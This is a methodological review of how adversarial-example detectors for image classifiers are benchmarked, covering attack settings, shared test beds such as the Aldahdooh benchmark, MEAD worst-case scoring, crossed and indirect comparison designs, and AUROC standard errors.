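Perturbation size can affect detection even when every attack succeeds. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) tests detectors on AutoAttack images for CIFAR-10 at several values of ε. AutoAttack fooled the target model every time at both 8/255 and 4/255. But at 4/255, a logistic regression detector missed 16% of attacks, up from 7% at 8/255, and its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, fell from 91.8% to 83.4%. Failed attacks can't explain this decline. At 1/255, the attack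 succeeded only 56% of the time, and the F1 score was 57.9%. The paper doesn't report AUROCs.

Other detectors do worse on large perturbations. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) computes two scores from the same target network. Recovery testing uses small networks, trained on clean images, to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last one. An input is suspicious if the reconstruction errors are large and concentrated in a few layers. Logit-layer testing alters the input slightly and measures how much the prediction changes relative to the change in the hidden layers, giving more weight to inputs on which the model is undecided. As ε grows, the AUROC of recovery testing generally rises, while that of logit-layer testing often falls.

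A plausible reason is that a larger ε leaves bigger errors in the hidden layers but also lets the attack move the image far enough from the boundary for the prediction to be stable again. The confidence sweep with LID and BIM's two stopping rules gave similarly mixed results, so researchers can't predict whether a stronger attack will be easier or harder to detect without knowing what the detector measures.

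The attack's loss can change where the adversarial examples end up. *MEAD* (Granese, Picot et al., 2022) shows this with a toy classifier that separates two clouds of points in the plane. PGD with cross-entropy moves points well into the other class's region. PGD with Gini impurity, a loss that is higher when the classifier is less certain, moves them to where the classifier is least certain. A detector trained on the cross-entropy points was 71% accurate on cross-entropy points and 62% accurate on Gini points. Another detector, trained on the Gini points, was 87% accurate on Gini points and 63% accurate on cross-entropy points.

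The toy example does not isolate the effect of the loss, because Granese and colleagues used ε = 1.2 for cross-entropy and ε = 5 for Gini so that each attack would cut the classifier's accuracy to 50%. To address the problem, they attack each image with several losses and count it as detected only if the detector catches every successful version. *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (2023) uses the same procedure with four losses each for FGSM, BIM and PGD. Both studies discard failed attacks, on the grounds that the resulting images are neither natural nor adversarial.

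### Why "default parameters" is not enough

A paper that reports only "default parameters" doesn't identify the settings, because defaults differ between libraries, as with the restarts and losses of Auto-PGD, and may change between versions of one library. Some defaults also search for a value instead of fixing one. In the version of *Foolbox* that Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) describe, all attacks tune their own parameters to find the smallest adversarial perturbation. An FGSM attack run with that version therefore has no single ε to look up, and it will fail less often than one with a fixed ε.

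Even a full list of attack settings can describe an attack with too few steps to use its whole perturbation budget. One defence that Pintor and colleagues re-examined had faced PGD with ε = 0.031, a step size of 0.003 and 10 iterations. Ten steps of 0.003 cover at most 0.030, just short of ε, even if they all go in the same direction. The model's accuracy was 48% under this attack and 0% with 100 iterations.

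To let others rebuild the attack, a paper should record:

- **Library and full version number.** The developers of ART promise consistent results only while the first two parts of the version number stay the same, according to *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*. CleverHans has a different rule. Its developers raise the first part whenever a bug fix changes a benchmark result, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* explains.
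- **Loss and goal.** The goal may be targeted or untargeted.
- **Norm, ε and input range.** An ε of 8 and an ε of 0.031 can describe the same attack.
- **Step size, iterations and restarts.** For Carlini-Wagner, the paper also needs κ, the starting value of c and the number of search rounds.
- **Stopping rule and returned image.** The code may return the last image, the first successful one or the one with the smallest perturbation.
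- **Success rate.** The paper should give it for images that the model originally classified correctly, and say whether failed attacks stayed in the test set.
- **Distribution of perturbation sizes.** The median and quartiles, on a stated pixel scale, would reveal many of the errors above. A PGD without the sign function would show up at once, because most of its perturbations would be far smaller than ε.

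The last two items are the most useful check because they are results rather than settings. If a second researcher gets the same success rate and the same distribution of perturbation sizes, small differences in the code probably don't matter much. The distribution of the model's confidence in the wrong class would also help, since two sets of images can have the same perturbation sizes but be misclassified with different confidence.

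### Releasing the adversarial inputs

Researchers can avoid much of this by publishing the adversarial images with the originals, so that anyone can measure the perturbations. In the 2021 comparison, for example, it is unclear whether ε for FGSM on CIFAR-10 was 0.05 or 0.03 in the PyTorch environment. Subtracting each original from its adversarial version would show which. If a licence prevents researchers from sharing the originals, they can publish a cryptographic hash of each one, as Cinà and colleagues do in AttackBench, so that others can check that they have the same images. The image files should store exact floating-point values, because rounding can undo an attack that stops just across the decision boundary.

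Published adversarial images reproduce an attack only against the target model they were made for, so other researchers also need that model's weights to rerun a detector on them. A network with the same architecture but different weights may classify many of the images correctly.

Attacks that minimize the perturbation produce adversarial examples that are especially likely to fail when the target model changes. Pintor and colleagues took DeepFool images made for an undefended network and tested them on a version of that network with JPEG compression and a modified output layer. The defended network classified most of them correctly (74% in their table, 85% in their appendix). PGD images made for the defended network itself reduced its accuracy to about 1%. Pintor and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to the low confidence of DeepFool's adversarial examples.

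Removing the images that fail to fool the new model only partly solves this problem, because the remaining images are a selected group. They are probably the ones that were furthest across the original model's decision boundary, or that lie where the two models make similar mistakes. A detector's AUROC on them measures how well it detects transferred attacks. Measuring how well it detects attacks aimed at the new model requires running the attack again on that model.

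## Common test beds: many detectors on the same target models

In a common test bed, researchers run every detector on the same target models and the same adversarial images, so differences between detectors' scores cannot come from differences in the models or images. Aldahdooh and colleagues built a large test bed with eight detectors, four datasets and more than twenty attack settings for each dataset. They can compare any two detectors directly, which is not possible when each detector is tested in its own environment, but their results do not give one stable ranking. On CIFAR-10 alone, six of the eight detectors have the highest detection rate on at least one attack.

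### Models, attacks and detectors in the benchmark

Aldahdooh and colleagues trained one target model per dataset. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used small convolutional architectures from the paper that introduced DNR, one of the eight detectors, and reached test accuracies of 98.73% and 89.11%. The SVHN network is nearly identical to the MNIST one and reached 94.98%. For Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes, they fine-tuned a DenseNet201, which reached 65%.

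All the adversarial images were made with the ART library. Every attack was untargeted, and the attacker did not know about the detector. The white-box attacks, which use the target model's gradients, were FGSM, BIM, PGD in three norms, DeepFool, JSMA, and the L∞ form of Carlini-Wagner with κ = 0 and 200 iterations, plus a high-confidence version of it. The four black-box attacks only query the model. The Square attack changes square patches at random positions, HopSkipJump works from the predicted classes, a spatial attack shifts and rotates the image, and a pixel attack alters a few pixels. The grey-box tests gave the target model images made by running the white-box attacks on a surrogate model trained for the same task.

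The detection rates cover only successful attacks, which matters because some attacks failed often. The Carlini-Wagner attack left the MNIST model with 39% accuracy, and its high-confidence version with ε = 8/255 left the CIFAR-10 model with 47% accuracy.

| Detector | What the score is based on | Adversarial examples used in training |
|---|---|---|
| KD+BU | kernel density and dropout uncertainty | the attack under test |
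| LID | local intrinsic dimensionality at each layer | the attack under test |
| NSS | 18 statistics of the pixel values that manipulation tends to disturb | PGD only |
| Feature squeezing | change in the prediction when the image has fewer colour levels or is smoother | none |
| MagNet | error of a network that learned to reproduce clean images | none |
| DNR | confidence of support vector machines that classify the image from three layers' activations | none |
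| SFAD | confidence of networks that read the same layers and may abstain, and their agreement with the target model | none |
| NIC | how well each layer's activations, and the change from one layer to the next, match clean images | none |

Aldahdooh and colleagues chose detectors with public source code, including their own, SFAD, and combined them in one testing environment. They list some changes but do not say which detectors run from the original code and which they ported. They left out the half of MagNet that tries to repair adversarial images, and did not optimise NIC's classifiers because that would have taken too long. For the same reason, they skipped DNR on Tiny ImageNet and NIC in the grey-box tests.

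LID has five stars on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN in the study's ratings of published results, meaning an average detection rate of at least 90%. In the study's own white-box tests, LID averages 76% on MNIST, 67% on CIFAR-10 and 59% on SVHN. These tests include many attacks with small perturbations that the original LID paper did not cover, so the drop does not show that the port is faulty.

### The ranking changes with the dataset and the attack

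These are the average detection rates for the white-box attacks, with the average false-positive rates in brackets:

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD+BU | 53.0% (2.3%) | 46.3% (3.9%) | 48.7% (8.6%) | 30.6% (1.9%) |
| LID | 76.1% (1.2%) | 67.1% (10.0%) | 58.5% (10.8%) | 45.9% (8.1%) |
| NSS | 77.2% (0%) | 47.9% (6.6%) | 54.2% (0.5%) | 44.8% (21.9%) |
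| Feature squeezing | 94.6% (5.3%) | 43.9% (5.1%) | 35.1% (5.1%) | 28.6% (5.3%) |
| MagNet | 78.7% (0.2%) | 10.1% (0.8%) | 40.4% (0.5%) | 1.2% (0.9%) |
| DNR | 67.2% (10.0%) | 27.2% (10.0%) | 34.5% (10.0%) | not tested |
| SFAD | 90.0% (10.8%) | 51.7% (10.9%) | 49.8% (11.0%) | 35.5% (16.4%) |
| NIC | 99.8% (10.1%) | 78.7% (10.1%) | 85.7% (10.0%) | 100% (10.1%) |

NIC leads on every dataset, but the order below it changes. Feature squeezing drops from second place on MNIST to sixth on CIFAR-10, and LID rises from sixth to second. MagNet catches more than three quarters of the attacks on MNIST but only one in ten on CIFAR-10. Aldahdooh and colleagues attribute the drop to the smaller perturbations on CIFAR-10, which leave reconstruction errors similar to those of clean images.

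NIC's result on Tiny ImageNet looks suspiciously good. It detected 100% of the adversarial images in all 21 white-box and black-box settings, though on CIFAR-10 it missed more than half of the weakest FGSM images. The clean and adversarial images may differ in something other than the perturbation, such as preprocessing. Running clean images through the attack code with a perturbation of zero, then scoring them with NIC, would test for this.

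The choice of attack changes the CIFAR-10 ranking even more than the choice of dataset does. Here ε is in units of 1/255 for the L∞ attacks:

| Attack | KD+BU | LID | NSS | Feature squeezing | MagNet | DNR | SFAD | NIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 8 | 35% | 53% | 88% | 29% | 1% | 32% | 68% | 44% |
| PGD, L∞, ε = 16 | 99.9% | 99% | 93% | 0.2% | 1% | 25% | 53% | 100% |
| PGD, L1, ε = 5 | 52% | 0% | 5% | 76% | 0.4% | 39% | 66% | 56% |
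| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 21% | 65% | 27% | 56% | 13% | 44% | 88% | 62% |
| JSMA | 59% | 82% | 47% | 78% | 1% | 53% | 95% | 52% |
| Square | 0% | 86% | 1% | 18% | 94.0% | 53% | 93.9% | 62% |
| Spatial | 44% | 94% | 32% | 22% | 2% | 56% | 93% | 49% |

An average over attacks therefore depends heavily on which attacks the researchers include. Of the 18 white-box settings on CIFAR-10, ten are versions of BIM or PGD, on which NIC averages 88% and SFAD 33%. If BIM and PGD were combined into one group and given the same weight as FGSM, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and JSMA, NIC's average would fall from 78.7% to 71.5% and SFAD's would rise from 51.7% to 71.4%, reducing the gap between them from 27 points to 0.1.

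Grey-box results show that a trained detector's performance can depend heavily on which model was attacked. LID detects 99% of L∞ PGD images with ε = 16/255 when they were made for the target model, but only 0.8% when made for the surrogate. KD+BU falls from 99.9% to 0.3%, while NSS falls only from 93% to 91%. A likely explanation is that PGD pushes an image deep into a wrong class of the model it attacks, but less deep into any class of another model. LID and KD+BU use the target model's activations and had learned to recognise the deep images, whereas NSS uses only the pixels.

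### Different false-positive rates

Aldahdooh and colleagues do not report AUROCs, and the detectors reject different shares of clean images, so a higher detection rate does not always mean a better detector. Against Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10, LID detects 65% of attacks and NIC 62%, but LID rejects 20.6% of clean images and NIC only 10.1%. At equal false-positive rates, NIC would almost certainly detect more attacks than LID.

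The gap between intended and measured false-positive rates affects MagNet most. The benchmark's settings specify a 5% false-positive rate on CIFAR-10, but the measured rate was 0.77%, so the threshold was much stricter than intended. On Carlini-Wagner images, MagNet detected 13% at that threshold, while DNR detected 44% with 10% false positives. Under the equal-variance normal model, these figures correspond to AUROCs of 0.82 for MagNet and 0.79 for DNR, which puts MagNet ahead. MagNet would have detected about 37% of the attacks at the intended 5% rate under the same model. The exact values are uncertain because real score distributions may differ from the model.

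A fixed threshold may also explain some of the lowest scores. On CIFAR-10, KD+BU detects 37% of L2 PGD images at ε = 0.25, 0.1% at ε = 0.3125 and 55% at ε = 0.5. Such small changes in ε are unlikely to cause this drop and recovery. The false-positive rate follows the same pattern, at 6.8%, 0.1% and 9.3%, so the detector at ε = 0.3125 classified almost every image as clean.

KD+BU and LID train a logistic regression with clean and noisy images as negatives, so there are probably at least two negatives for every adversarial image. When the measurements carry little information, the regression gives every image around a one-third probability of being adversarial, below the usual cut-off of one half. The detector then flags nothing, even if adversarial images tend to score slightly higher than clean ones. AUROC would still reflect that difference because it uses no cut-off. On Tiny ImageNet,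 KD+BU has a detection rate and a false-positive rate of exactly zero for seven of the 17 white-box settings. These zeros may be due more to the cut-off than to kernel density.

Aldahdooh and colleagues trained NSS on PGD versions of the whole test set and describe no separate test images for it, whereas they held out 30% of the images for KD+BU and LID. If they tested NSS on its training images, its false-positive rate of 0% on MNIST is too low.

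### An earlier test of ten detectors

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) re-evaluated ten detection methods from seven papers. Carlini and Wagner used one target model for MNIST (99.4% accuracy), one for CIFAR-10 (91.5%), and the targeted L2 form of their own attack throughout. Several of the original papers had relied on FGSM and JSMA, which are weaker attacks. Six of the methods were significantly less effective than their inventors had believed, even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector. Attacks designed for each method evaded all ten.

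Two of these methods train a neural network to recognise adversarial images, one by adding an eleventh class to the target model and the other by building a separate classifier. Carlini and Wagner reimplemented both, and their versions detected nearly 100% of FGSM and JSMA images. This makes a serious error in their code unlikely, so any lower score on another attack or dataset is probably due to the method itself.

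On MNIST, the two methods also detected 98.5% and 98% of the Carlini-Wagner images after training on that attack. On CIFAR-10, detecting 70% of attacks required a false-positive rate of 40%, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71 in the equal-variance model. The inventors had not claimed that the methods worked on CIFAR-10, but readers who saw only the MNIST results would have expected far better. Carlini and Wagner warn against evaluating on MNIST alone. The later benchmark supports the warning because all eight of its detectors have a lower white-box average on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

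### Scoring the worst attack instead of the average

MEAD, the 2022 framework of Granese and colleagues, replaces the average over attacks with its stricter rule that the detector must catch every successful version of an image. Suppose four attacks each fool the model on the same five images:

| | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Attack D | All caught? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | caught | caught | caught | caught | yes |
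| Image 2 | missed | caught | caught | caught | no |
| Image 3 | caught | missed | caught | caught | no |
| Image 4 | caught | caught | missed | caught | no |
| Image 5 | caught | caught | caught | missed | no |

The detector catches 80% of the images from every attack, so its average is 80%, but its MEAD score is 20%. If all four attacks had escaped detection on image 5 instead, both scores would be 80%. The gap between the two scores therefore depends on whether the detector misses the same images for every attack, which the separate detection rates do not show.

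The rule also applies to AUROC. The detector catches every version of an image only if the lowest score among them is above the threshold, so the AUROC under MEAD uses that lowest score. For example, suppose a detector gives four clean images scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. It gives four other images scores of 0.35, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 under one attack, and 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.35 under another. Each attack alone has an AUROC of 0.8125. The lowest scores per attacked image are 0.35, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.35, which give an AUROC of 0.625.

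The Aldahdooh benchmark does not use this rule, but its detection rates put an upper limit on the possible MEAD scores. If an attack fools the model on a share s of images and the detector catches a share r of those, at least s(1 − r) of the images have an adversarial version that the detector misses. The worst-case rate is then at most 1 − s(1 − r). For the 18 white-box settings on CIFAR-10, the upper limits are 52% for NIC, about 16% for SFAD and less than 1% for feature squeezing, compared with average detection rates of 79%, 52% and 44%.

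The average across attacks describes an attacker who picks one attack at random and tries once, while the worst case describes an attacker who can submit several versions of an image until one gets through. The second attacker needs no knowledge of the detector. The worst case can be too pessimistic for a system that tracks its users, because the operator might notice the earlier attempts.

MEAD scores from different papers are hard to compare because adding an attack can lower but never raise the score on images where another attack already fools the target model. A target model that resists most of the attacks also makes the detector's task easier, because fewer adversarial versions of each image remain.

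*A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* answers MEAD by combining several existing detectors without retraining them. Let p_k be detector k's probability that an image is adversarial. The combined probability q is the one that keeps the largest disagreement with any detector as small as possible:

minimise over q: max over k of [ p_k ln(p_k / q) + (1 − p_k) ln((1 − p_k) / (1 − q)) ]

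The expression in brackets is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly q represents p_k. For a yes-or-no question, only the highest and lowest p_k affect the minimax value. If four detectors give 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, their mean is 0.275 but the minimax value is 0.5, so the three detectors that miss the attack no longer outweigh the one that catches it.

The study reports that, on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the combination consistently outperforms individual state-of-the-art detectors under MEAD's rule, even when it combines simple detectors that do worse on their own. However, one detector's false alarm also carries more weight than it would in a mean. The theory assumes a detector for each attack strategy, so good results on those strategies are weaker evidence of how well the combination would detect an attack that none of its detectors has learned.

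### Two recent papers

Yun and colleagues present their 2025 comparison in the form of a common test bed, with AUROCs for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-121 on ImageNet. Their RLT detector combines recovery testing and logit-layer testing. These are some of the results, in per cent, with LID and LNG trained on the attacks under test:

| Dataset and attack | LID | LNG | BEYOND | RLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
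| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 73.61 | 99.88 | 98.89 | 99.85 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 56.33 | 84.03 | 99.16 | 99.99 |
| CIFAR-10, Square | 85.94 | 98.82 | 99.27 | 95.95 |
| ImageNet, FGSM | 99.24 | 99.53 | 97.59 | 97.60 |
| ImageNet, PGD | 98.09 | 98.42 | 96.26 | 99.99 |
| ImageNet, Carlini-Wagner | 58.83 | 86.05 | 95.46 | 91.19 |

LNG compares an image with a graph of its neighbours, while BEYOND uses a large, separately trained network to compare the image with altered copies. BEYOND and RLT don't need adversarial examples for training, so their scores are the same for seen and unseen attacks. LID's score on ImageNet PGD drops from 98.09% to 52.56% when PGD is unseen.

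Some of the rival detectors' scores probably come from earlier papers. Yun and colleagues write that they chose the ImageNet model and attack strengths "to align with baselines", which they would have needed to do before copying scores. They give a standard deviation over five runs for every method except LNG, so LNG's scores are the most likely to be copied. In a separate test with an attacker who knows the detector, they call the figures for BEYOND and another rival "reported" values. Their experiments section does not say whether they re-ran or reimplemented the other methods.

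The standard deviations also suggest that the rows may come from different papers, because the rivals and the new detector seem to use different scales. On CIFAR-10, the rivals' standard deviations lie between 0.008 and 0.029, while those of the new detector's versions range from 0.000 to 0.344. A figure such as 61.55 ± 0.023 would be remarkably stable if both numbers were percentages. If the 0.023 is on a scale from 0 to 1, it means 2.3 percentage points, which is more plausible. But 0.344 on that scale would be 34 points, far too much for five runs around 85%.

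If rows were copied, the detectors shared an architecture and attack settings but not necessarily the trained weights or the adversarial images. Different weights can shift an AUROC by several points, as in Karkar and colleagues' ResNet-110 tests. RLT's lead over BEYOND on ImageNet FGSM (97.60% to 97.59%) is too small to be meaningful, but its lead of almost 44 points over LID on AutoAttack is unlikely to come from the weights alone.

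The metric is the main obstacle in the other paper. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests a batch of inputs rather than a single one. The method compares the batch with a reference set of clean images to test whether both could come from the same distribution. The two signs of an attack are a change in how widely the features spread and a change in how they respond to random noise. A permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the two sets together, sets a threshold that limits false alarms to 5%. The score is the test power, the share of adversarial batches that the method detects at that threshold.

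Test power should not be listed beside AUROC in a table, because a test on many inputs can have power close to 1 even when single inputs are hard to classify. If adversarial scores average 0.8 standard deviations above clean ones, the AUROC is 0.71, and at a 5% false alarm rate the detector catches 20% of single adversarial inputs. Averaging the scores of ten adversarial inputs increases the shift relative to the spread by a factor of √10, which raises the power to 81%. With 50 inputs, the power is above 99.9%.

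Zhou and colleagues compare USAD with other batch tests based on maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far apart the averages of two samples are after a mathematical transformation. On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, under PGD with ε = 4/255, USAD has a power of 1.000 with ten inputs, compared with 0.752 for MMD-DUAL, the next-best test, and 0.292 for SAMMD. They also test a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They exclude detectors such as LID from these comparisons because such detectors classify each input separately and do not control the false-alarm rate in the same way. For older batch tests, they refer readers to the SAMMD paper, so USAD is ranked above those tests only indirectly.

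The scores for competing detectors in *USAD* are probably new measurements, because they cover the same batch sizes and mixtures of clean and adversarial inputs as the new method's scores. The main text does not specify whose code produced them. The results for two of these detectors, MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE, seem to be swapped between two tables. For the same attack, target model and batch size, with 50 adversarial inputs, MMDAgg scores 0.912 and MMD-FUSE 1.000 in one table, but MMDAgg scores 1.000 and MMD-FUSE 0.908 in the other.

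As with AUROC, the composition of the test set affects the ranking. In fully adversarial batches, USAD and its measure of feature spread both have a power of 1.000. In batches of 50 with 80% clean inputs, USAD's power falls to 0.350, while the power of the spread measure alone falls to 0.778.

### Strengths and limits of a shared target model

Using the same images for every detector makes small differences easier to detect. For two detectors with AUROCs near 0.92, tested on separate samples of 1,000 images per class, the standard error of the difference is about 0.0085. If they share the images and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to about 0.004. This advantage disappears if one of the scores comes from another paper.

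However, whoever builds the test bed has to get every detector working in one framework, and a mistake in porting one detector affects only that detector, as with MagNet's threshold in the Aldahdooh benchmark. Running each ported detector on its original attack first, as Carlini and Wagner did with the two neural-network detectors, catches many such mistakes, but it takes time and requires the original settings.

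Detectors tested against the same attacks may still be tuned unequally. Aldahdooh and colleagues invented SFAD, so they knew it better than the other detectors they tested, and they acknowledge that they did not optimise NIC. NIC still has a higher white-box average than SFAD on all four datasets, so unequal tuning cannot explain its lead. It could explain some of SFAD's lead over the remaining detectors.

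Any target model favors some detectors over others. KD+BU needs dropout in the network, and its uncertainty score depends on where the dropout layers are and how many neurons they drop. DNR and SFAD require choosing three suitable layers. The original version of LID uses every layer, so a deeper network gives its logistic regression more input features. Testing a detector on the architectures from its own paper does not always give it an advantage. DNR was tested on its original MNIST and CIFAR-10 architectures and still came seventh of eight in the white-box average on both.

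The benchmark also has only one trained network per dataset, so it cannot show how much the ranking would vary if someone trained the same architecture again. More test images would reduce the sampling error for that one network but would not measure the variation between networks.

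## How to design a fair comparison

Two detectors' published AUROCs can come from different experiments even when the dataset and metric match, so comparing them in one table may not be fair. Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues (2025) checked how often this happens in a neighbouring field, cyber defences built on generative adversarial networks (pairs of networks in which one learns to produce realistic data and the other to tell it from real data). Their review, *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity*, has since been extended to June 2026 and covers 231 experimental studies. They found 150 candidate comparisons with matching dataset and metric labels. None had both an equivalent train-test split and equivalent preprocessing, and six were invalid because they compared a result with itself.

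Missing information may explain some of these failures. Only 160 of the 231 studies described how they validated their results, 16 reported repeated runs, and two gave their random seeds. Most of the studies detect attacks on networks and devices rather than altered photographs, so the figure of zero in 150 may not hold for adversarial-example detectors. It does show that we can't infer that two experiments are the same because their labels match.

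### Three designs

A researcher who runs the detectors instead of copying scores has to decide which ones to run in each environment. For CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues had four detectors (their own, kernel density, LID and model mutation testing) and two environments, which gave eight possible combinations.

| Design | Question it answers | Combinations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Own-environment comparison | Does the new detector beat each rival on the target models and attacks that came with that rival? | 5 |
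| Common test bed | Which detector does best on this target model and these attacks? | 4 |
| Crossed design | How much of a difference in AUROC comes from the detector, how much from the environment, and does the ranking depend on the environment? | 8 |

Comparing each detector in its own environment suits a paper that introduces one detector and claims that it beats existing ones, especially if their code runs in different frameworks. Comparing detectors on a common test bed suits someone who has to choose one for a particular classifier, because they need the ranking on that classifier. That ranking may not hold for other target models.

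A crossed design runs every detector in every environment. It best supports claims that a detector is better in general, or that a particular condition explains a low score. It also takes the most work, because each detector has to run outside its original environment. On CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues would have needed three more combinations: kernel density and LID in the PyTorch environment, and mutation testing in the Keras one. Kernel density and LID would have been fairly easy to add, since both can work from saved activations. Mutation testing alters the network's weights, so someone would have to rewrite the mutation code for Keras or convert the Keras network to PyTorch.

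### What a crossed table separates

The 2021 results already contain a small crossed table, because all four versions of the new detector ran in both environments. These are their AUROCs against FGSM on CIFAR-10, with means and changes added:

| Version of the detector | Keras | PyTorch | Mean | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.7120 | 0.8994 | 0.806 | +0.187 |
| BIM (L2) | 0.6474 | 0.8998 | 0.774 | +0.252 |
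| JSMA | 0.6537 | 0.8808 | 0.767 | +0.227 |
| Decision-based | 0.6977 | 0.8746 | 0.786 | +0.177 |
| Mean | 0.678 | 0.889 | 0.783 | +0.211 |

Each AUROC in such a table is the sum of four parts:

AUROC(d, e) = m + a(d) + b(e) + g(d, e)

Here m is the mean of the whole table, a(d) is detector d's mean minus m, and b(e) is environment e's mean minus m. The interaction g(d, e) is the remainder. For the L2 version in Keras, m + a(d) + b(e) = 0.7832 − 0.0096 − 0.1055 = 0.6681. The measured AUROC is 0.6474, so the interaction is −0.0207, which means this version did worse in Keras than expected from its own average and the environment's average.

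Mean AUROC differs by 0.211 between environments but by at most 0.038 between detectors. Comparing one version's Keras score with another's PyTorch score would therefore mostly measure the effect of the environment. Detector and environment also interact enough to change the ranking. The decision-based version scores 0.050 higher than the L2 version in Keras but 0.025 lower in PyTorch, a shift of 0.076.

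These four detectors are similar in that each counts the steps of an attack. Detectors that work in different ways could have larger interactions. One measurement per combination can't separate the interaction from random error, so a crossed design needs repeated runs.

### An indirect ranking

LID and mutation testing never ran in the same environment in the 2021 comparison, but the BIM-based detector ran in both environments and can serve as a common reference. On FGSM for CIFAR-10, LID's AUROC is 0.0771 above the BIM-based detector's in Keras, and mutation testing's is 0.0377 below it in PyTorch. By this measure, LID is ahead by 0.1148, although mutation testing has the higher raw AUROC (0.8617 against 0.7891).

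The table below applies the same calculation, which Zhao and colleagues did not make, to their AUROCs for the three attacks that both environments share. A positive figure in the last two columns favours LID.

| Dataset and attack | LID minus BIM-based detector, Keras | Mutation testing minus BIM-based detector, PyTorch | LID minus mutation testing, raw | LID minus mutation testing, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
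| CIFAR-10, FGSM | +0.0771 | −0.0377 | −0.0726 | +0.1148 |
| CIFAR-10, JSMA | −0.0075 | −0.0208 | −0.0207 | +0.0133 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | −0.0185 | −0.0113 | +0.0736 | −0.0072 |
| MNIST, FGSM | −0.0761 | −0.0266 | −0.0456 | −0.0495 |
| MNIST, JSMA | −0.0266 | −0.0043 | −0.0285 | −0.0223 |
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | −0.0498 | −0.0294 | −0.0074 | −0.0204 |

On CIFAR-10, the order reverses for all three attacks. On MNIST, it reverses for none of them, and mutation testing stays ahead throughout.

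Medical researchers use the same subtraction to compare two drugs that were each tested only against a placebo. Bucher and colleagues introduced it in 1997, according to *Methods for Indirect Treatment Comparison*. The method assumes that each drug's advantage over the placebo would have been the same in the other drug's trial. Jansen and Naci (2013), in *Is network meta-analysis as valid as standard pairwise meta-analysis?*, explain that this fails when the trials differ in effect modifiers, which are patient characteristics that change how much a treatment helps. Statins, for example, reduce mortality more in people who already have coronary artery disease. If severity is an effect modifier, and one drug's trials have 30% severe cases while the other's have 70%, the indirect comparison is biased.

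A condition that changes every detector's AUROC by the same amount cancels out when one AUROC is subtracted from another, but a condition that affects the reference detector more than its rivals does not. The weak Keras model may be such a condition, because Zhao and colleagues blame it for their own detector's low score on FGSM. If it lowered the AUROC of the BIM-based reference detector more than that of LID, part of LID's 0.0771 lead is due to the weak model and would disappear on a better one.

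The indirect ranking implies that LID would score 0.8994 + 0.0771 = 0.9765 against FGSM in the PyTorch environment. This is plausible, since Lee and colleagues measured 0.982 and 0.997 for LID in PyTorch, though with different networks and attack code. LID would stay ahead of mutation testing with any score above 0.8617.

Changing the reference version gives a rough idea of how fragile each reversal is. On CIFAR-10, the reversals for FGSM and Carlini-Wagner hold whichever of the four versions of the new detector is the reference. With the decision-based version, the JSMA reversal on CIFAR-10 disappears, and the order for JSMA on MNIST reverses. The gap between two versions shifts between environments by up to 0.076 for FGSM, 0.023 for JSMA and 0.026 for Carlini-Wagner. Shifts this large could eliminate the indirect leads for JSMA and Carlini-Wagner, but not for FGSM.

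A lead of 0.077 also can't carry over to an environment where the reference detector already scores 0.99, because an AUROC cannot exceed 1. Medical researchers often avoid such limits by comparing results on a logarithmic scale, as *Evidence Synthesis via Indirect Treatment Comparisons in the European Framework* describes. For AUROCs, one can instead convert each score to the separation d of the equal-variance normal model. All three CIFAR-10 reversals remain after this conversion, with LID ahead by 0.6 standard deviations on FGSM and 0.5 on JSMA, and mutation testing ahead by 1.2 on Carlini-Wagner. The 1.2 figure is unstable because the reference detector's score of 0.9984 is so close to 1.

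Jansen and Naci point out that researchers with only indirect evidence cannot test the assumption against results. They can only check whether the likely effect modifiers are balanced, and Jansen and Naci advise listing these before looking at the results. For detectors, it would be better to run LID on the GoogLeNet in the PyTorch environment, because that one combination would give a direct comparison with mutation testing on the same images.

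### The standard error of an AUROC

An AUROC varies with the particular images in the test set. Hanley and McNeil's approximation of its standard error, as given in *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018), needs only the AUROC A, the number n of adversarial inputs and the number k of non-adversarial ones. Without its correction for ties, it is:

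SE² = [ A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (k − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / [ (n − 1)(k − 1) ]

Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

Q₁ estimates the probability that two random adversarial inputs both score higher than the same clean input. Q₂ estimates the probability that one adversarial input scores higher than two random clean ones. The two expressions are exact only for exponentially distributed scores, but *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* finds close agreement, on 40 real problems, between the approximation and an estimate that uses all the scores. The two largest discrepancies were in problems with only 8 and 16 positives.

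At an AUROC of 0.90, the standard error is about 0.007 with 1,000 clean and 1,000 adversarial images, and 0.023 with 100 of each. Adding clean images helps little when adversarial ones are scarce. With 100 adversarial and 1,000 clean images, the standard error is still 0.021. A researcher whose attack rarely succeeds should therefore attack more images rather than add clean ones.

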